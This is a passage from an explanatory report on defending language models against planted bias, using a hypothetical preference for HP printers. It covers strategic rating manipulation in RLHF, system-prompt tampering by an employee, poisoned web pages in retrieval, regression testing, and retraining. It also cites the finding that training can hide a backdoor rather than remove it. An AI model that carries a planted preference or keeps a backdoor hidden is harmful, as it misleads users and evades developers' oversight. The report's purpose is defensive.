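Another approach changes how the developer combines ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work showing that standard methods behave like a Borda count, a voting system that gives each option a point for each rival ranked below it. Someone who wants HP to win such a vote can rank Epson last, even if they think it is the second-best brand. The paper proposes a method that better resists this dishonesty without paying raters to be truthful. The method may offer less protection against one person who controls a hundred accounts.

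Developers can also look for harmful ratings after collecting them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much individual ratings affected a reward model and used these estimates to detect common biases among raters. A developer could use the same method to look for accounts whose ratings all push towards one brand, although an attacker trying to hide might be harder to find than an ordinary biased rater.

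### System prompts and model files

The system prompt is usually short enough for one person to read, which makes it much easier to protect than training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a company have several people approve a new model before deploying it, and keep a log of who approved it and what tests it passed. The same rules would suit changes to the system prompt.

Companies have to build the rules for changing a model's prompt into their software. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and by its own account an employee bypassed it. Requiring a second person's approval would slow urgent corrections, but a company could let one employee restore an earlier approved prompt while requiring two people to approve new wording.

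Publishing the system prompt and its past versions lets outsiders see when an instruction changed and test its effect. This is most useful against an owner who would be embarrassed by a slanted instruction. But users can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and publishing it doesn't reveal a bias in the weights.

Regular checksum comparisons can protect a finished model's weights, but they are harder to use during training because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed file to compare. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full record of every training step would probably require too much storage, and that many of their security measures would make developers less productive.

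### Ranking sources in retrieval

A search tool can favour sources it trusts by adding a bonus to their scores:

**score = relevance + bonus for trusted sources**

The size of the bonus for trusted pages is hard to choose. Suppose the relevance of useful pages ranges from 0.70 to 0.80. With a bonus of 0.20, every trusted page outranks every untrusted one, so a small website with the best answer never appears near the top. With a bonus of 0.02, a page whose relevance an attacker has raised to 0.80 outranks a trusted page with a relevance of 0.75.

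*Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues for limiting how many places untrusted text can fill. If only two of the ten pages a chatbot reads can come from untrusted sources, a propaganda network can't crowd out the other eight, however many pages it publishes. A false claim could still appear on those two pages, and if trusted sources ignore a subject, the chatbot might have nothing else to read about it.

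The paper studies the stored memory of AI agents, so its results may not carry over to web search. In one of its tests, none of the harmless untrusted text was useful, which made suppressing untrusted text look better than it would in practice. The method also requires someone to decide which sources to trust, and knowing who published a page doesn't establish whether the page is true.

### Testing each release against the last

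Comparing each new release with the previous one can catch a bias that got past the earlier defences. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automatic tests after pretraining and at several points in post-training. If one of these tests finds a preference for HP that the previous test did not, the developer knows which stage to investigate.

Reliably finding a two-point tilt on any of 100 subjects would take about 2.3 million answers from each version of the model, allowing for the extra false alarms from running 100 tests. A large company could probably afford that, but blind audits suggest that testers often miss behaviour they haven't thought to ask about.

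Comparing each release only with the previous one can also miss a gradual change. If a bias grows by one point with each release, no single comparison may look alarming, but after five releases the bias will have grown by five points. The developer can detect this by also testing each release against an older version. Neither comparison will reveal a bias that was already present in the oldest version tested.

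### Repairing a biased model

A slanted system prompt takes minutes to correct once someone has found the problem. Blocking a biased web page can be almost as quick, though other pages may repeat its claims. A bias in the weights takes longer to repair, so a developer may first return to an earlier version of the model or add a corrective instruction to the prompt. The earlier version may lack useful improvements, and the instruction hides the bias without removing it from the weights.

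Further training on clean text may weaken a planted preference without removing it, as it did in the pretraining experiments. Banerjee and Aarne say post-training can suppress obvious bias but often leaves subtle patterns. Training directly against the bias may also mislead the developer. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Hubinger and others that training a model to stop showing a backdoor can hide the backdoor instead of removing it. A model trained to answer 500 printer questions neutrally might still favour HP when answering others, so the developer should test the repair with questions not used in training.

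Removing the poison and retraining is more reliable, but the cost depends on where the poison entered. If it was in the example answers, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only post-training. If it was scattered through the web text, the developer may have to repeat pretraining. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four server nodes. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a very large model has 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, so it would need

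**(5 trillion ÷ 1.3 billion) × (100 trillion ÷ 52 billion) ≈ 7.4 million**

times as much computation. The true figure could be much lower, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. It would still be a very expensive way to remove a two-point preference for a printer brand.

Retraining also requires finding the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne think this is easier when the developer already knows what the bias is, because the developer can then search for text about HP rather than for anything suspicious. Even then, retraining fixes only one model. Models distilled from the biased version keep any bias they learned from it, and its answers may already be in the training data for the next model.

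### Several models as insurance

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several companies and have employees use one to check another's output. This gives less protection if the models share a bias.

Suppose someone asks three assistants to choose between HP and Epson and follows the majority. An unbiased assistant picks each brand half the time, and a biased one picks HP 56% of the time. If their answers are otherwise independent, the chance that the majority picks HP depends on how many of the assistants are biased.

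| Assistants with the six-point tilt | Tilt in the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| One of three | 3 points |
| Two of three | 6 points |
| All three | 9 points |

Using three models halves a bias that only one of them has, but increases a bias they all share by half. A shared bias is most likely to come from the web. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open training sets, DCLM and FineWeb. Commercial developers may use different data, but buying models from several companies probably protects better against a rogue employee or an edited prompt than against planted web pages.

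### Legal and voluntary duties

Some laws cover parts of this problem. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must also test it and protect it against cyberattacks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders.

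These duties would do more to protect a model from tampering than to reveal a planted preference. A summary that names the main sources of training data won't show that a contractor added 60 answers praising a printer company. Neither law requires an outside audit for this kind of bias. The American guidance on ideological neutrality addresses bias more directly, but it covers only federal purchases.

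Developers can promise more than the law requires, as xAI did when it promised to publish Grok's system prompts. But a company can drop such promises, and outsiders can more easily verify that it published a prompt than that it carried out the checks behind the prompt.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will lead companies to invest enough in these defences. They recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security firms try to poison leading models, publish voluntary security standards and help developers share information about attacks. They also want independent tests for political bias, but warn that official judgments could become politicised because people disagree about what is neutral. Inspectors could avoid much of that dispute by checking who changed a model and whether they had permission, although this would not catch a bias that the model's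 owner had approved.
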